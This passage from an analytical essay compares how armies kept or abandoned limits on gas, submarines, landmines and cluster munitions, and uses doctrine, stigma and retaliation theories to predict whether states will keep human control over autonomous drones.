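The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, though many states reserved the right to reply in kind. When the Second World War began, Britain and Germany repeated their promises not to use gas first, but both prepared to use it. Neither used it on the battlefield, even when its survival was at stake. This restraint applied only to fighting between armies. Germany murdered Jews and others with gas in its death camps.

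Both sides had incidents they could have used as excuses for gas attacks. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas, which killed several Germans. The German command correctly assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. In December 1943, at Bari in Italy, German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in case the Allies needed to retaliate. The raid killed about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, many of them through contaminated water and air. The Allies censored the medical reports and, when they could no longer keep the secret, prepared a statement that their policy was still not to use gas first.

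British commanders also ignored distant violations. In 1942 they had little doubt that Japan was using gas in China, but preferred to say nothing because British retaliation might bring gas attacks on India. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the Chiefs of Staff still refused to accept the evidence.

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China. Neither the Ethiopians nor the Chinese could retaliate with gas, so the ban held only where both sides had it.

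The ban on gas warfare is under strain again. Fenbert (2026), in *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*, reports a joint statement from November calling on Russia to stop using toxic chemicals and riot control agents as a method of warfare in Ukraine. Russia denies using chemical weapons. Police can legally use riot control agents such as tear gas, so soldiers already have a supply of chemicals that are banned in battle.

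### Landmines and cluster munitions

The Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, forbids the use, production, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. It opened for signature in December 1997, and 122 countries signed in the first two days. Russia never joined. According to Delval and Rogers (2025), in *Legality and Reality*, the five states that have now left the treaty joined between 2003 and 2012, when few governments expected a Russian attack on NATO.

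In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern flank (quoted in JURIST, *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns*, 2025). Finland also cited growing threats to its security (Euromaidan Press, *Ban lifted*). Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls the five exits the largest number from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

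| State | Treaty | Joined | Gave notice | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 2011 | September 2024 | Left on 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia | Landmines | 2004 | June 2025 | Left on 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | Landmines | 2005 | June 2025 | Left on 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Landmines | 2003 | June 2025 | Left on 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 2012 | July 2025 | Left on 10 January 2026 |
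| Poland | Landmines | 2012 | August 2025 | Left on 20 February 2026 |
| Ukraine | Landmines | 2005 | "Suspension" in July 2025 | Disputed; no recognised exit |

Lithuania was the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Its government argued that it could not safely give up an effective defence that Russia was using. Lithuania had no such weapons at the time, so leaving gave it a new option. It went further with landmines, which it planned to start producing in early 2026 in cooperation with Finland, according to Brussels Signal (2025).

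The five states left the landmine treaty lawfully, and most objections concern the consequences. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that the states put civilians at risk unnecessarily. The mine-clearance charity MAG acknowledged their fear of Russia but asked them to keep following the treaty's norms after leaving. Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

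Ukraine's legal case is much weaker. President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, pointing out that Russia was not a party and used mines on a large scale. But under the treaty, a state in an armed conflict when its six months' notice runs out stays bound until the conflict ends. In July, Ukraine instead notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty, and it says the suspension will last as long as the war. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this.

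General treaty law sometimes lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. That argument is hard to make here because the drafters foresaw that a party might be at war and wrote a clause for it. They also had each party promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. Ukraine had weakened its commitment before the suspension by accepting American mines after President Biden approved the supply in November 2024.

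The withdrawal clause seems to have affected the timing of the other exits. A government that waits for an invasion loses the legal right to leave, so one that expects an invasion has reason to leave early. The CCW has a similar clause, so if its members adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons, the states that feel most threatened may leave it, or refuse to join, while still at peace.

### Military doctrine, stigma or fear of retaliation

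In *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro argues that when nations at war still cooperate on limits, which limits survive depends largely on what each country's armed forces believe about how to win wars. When an enemy accidentally breaks a limit, officers who have trained for the restricted method treat the accident as proof that the limit has failed, while officers who dislike the method explain it away.

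Gas fits this account well. German officers planned fast armoured attacks, which gas would have slowed by contaminating ground and clogging supply lines. British officers remembered gas as a weapon that brought civilian chemists into their work. The submarine evidence also fits. In December 1939 a British submarine found the German liner Bremen within range, surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the rule required. The liner was carrying troops, so the submarine's captain could lawfully have torpedoed it without warning.

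The American submarine campaign fits Legro's theory much less well. He notes that the United States neglected the submarine between the wars, and its crews had trained for a different kind of fighting. His theory implies that the US Navy should have been slow to abandon the rule, but it did so within hours. A few senior officers had made other plans, and those plans mattered more than the training of the whole submarine force. If "doctrine" includes any plan a senior officer has made, the theory explains the case but is of little use for predicting what a navy will do.

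The political scientist Richard Price emphasises the stigma on chemical weapons, which marks whoever uses them as uncivilised. He told BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement* that states that used gas would not admit it, which helped confirm that using it was abnormal. The longer armies went without using gas, the more people believed that nobody should. In *Taboo or Not Taboo*, Price (2013) argued that even the large chemical attack in Syria that year strengthened the norm, because both sides denied responsibility.

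The stigma does not depend only on how cruel a weapon is. Legro points out that the Allies burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some considered it illegitimate to kill them there with gas. Price's account also helps explain why the landmine ban lost members so quickly. Armies had routinely laid mines for decades before 1997, and many never stopped, so the ban lacked the long period of non-use that protects the ban on gas. But stigma cannot have been the only thing that kept armies from using gas in 1939, since both sides had used it heavily only 21 years earlier.

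Fear of retaliation and low military value explain much of this record more simply. Britain and Germany could each have gassed the other's cities, but neither did, while Italy and Japan used gas on people who could not retaliate. Russia already used mines, so Finland and Poland gained no restraint from it by keeping the landmine ban. Fear of retaliation explains bombing less well, since Churchill had Berlin raided even though he could expect Germany to attack London in response. He had come to believe that bombing might win the war, and this outweighed the fear.

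That example also shows why a weapon's value is hard to separate from the doctrine of the service that operates it. A prime minister learns what a weapon can do mainly from that service, and RAF intelligence exaggerated the effects of its raids. In 1944 the RAF opposed using gas partly because gas would have displaced high explosive and incendiary bombs. The RAF considered those bombs well proven, although the bomber offensive was not working as intended.

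No single explanation accounts for all four cases. Retaliation and military value explain them best overall, provided that value means how useful commanders believed a weapon was at the time. Legro's account adds a way to identify those beliefs before a war starts, by reading training manuals and budgets. Price's account is most useful for gas, particularly for explaining why the limit on its use survived after 1945.

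### Predictions for human control

On Legro's account, whether a state keeps people in control depends on what its soldiers practise. An army that trains crews to abort when the link fails will probably keep doing so and treat a drone that attacks without approval as a malfunction, while one that trains crews to launch and move on will probably treat human approval as an obstacle. Israel fits this account fairly well, because an intelligence commander called people a "bottleneck" before the war in which review became so brief. Taiwan's exercises, particularly what crews do when the umpires cut their radio links, should therefore be more informative than its officials' assurances.

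The American submarine campaign suggests a limit to this prediction. In 1941 the navy still needed its crews to carry out the new policy, and habit made many captains too cautious at first. But if headquarters orders a software update that removes a drone's wait for approval, the crew's training affects only whether they launch the drone.

Price's account gives little reason to expect a strong limit on autonomous weapons at present. They have a stigmatising nickname, "killer robots", but one such weapon, the Harpy, has been on sale for decades, so armies have had no long period without them. Photographs of gas victims helped to make gas abhorrent, but a photograph of someone killed by a drone looks the same whether a pilot or software chose the target.

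Whether a state admits using a weapon is one sign of how stigmatized the weapon is. States accused of using gas almost always deny it, but Mykhailo Fedorov, shortly after leaving office, openly described Ukrainian tests of drones that chose their own targets. He evidently did not expect the admission to disgrace his country. Some versions of the reported Ukrainian rule on final targeting are stricter about people than about vehicles, which suggests that a stigma may be forming around autonomous weapons that target people. If so, governments will probably become more secretive about attacks on people by these weapons while continuing to publicize interceptors.

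If restraint depends on retaliation and military value, human control should last longest where autonomy adds little, such as with fibre-optic drones near the front, and fail first in long-range attacks under jamming. The threat of retaliation also deters a breach only if the enemy would notice it. Suppose dropping human approval brings a gain *g*, retaliation would cause a loss *c*, and the enemy notices with probability *d*. The breach is worthwhile whenever *g* is greater than *d* × *c*. If the loss would be five times the gain, the threat deters only when the enemy has more than a 20 per cent chance of noticing.

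The use of gas was almost certain to be discovered, because the victims' injuries showed what had happened. When a submarine torpedoed a liner, survivors could say whether it had given a warning. A drone that attacks without human approval usually destroys itself, and the people it hits cannot know whether a person or the software chose them. Armies can also falsify records, as a German staff officer proposed in 1939, and a drone crew could just as easily log an unapproved strike as approved.

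Secrecy may also prevent some escalation. The attacks on the Athenia and London mattered because they became public within hours, and each government could present the other as the one that had broken the limit. A government can use a breach as a pretext only if it can show that the breach happened, though suspicion alone may still lead an army to drop its own limit.

Leaving the landmine treaty required parliamentary votes, a notice to the UN and a six-month wait, which gave opponents time to object. A ministry could abandon a promise on human control without any of these steps and, as Stark did, tell only the commanders who needed to know.
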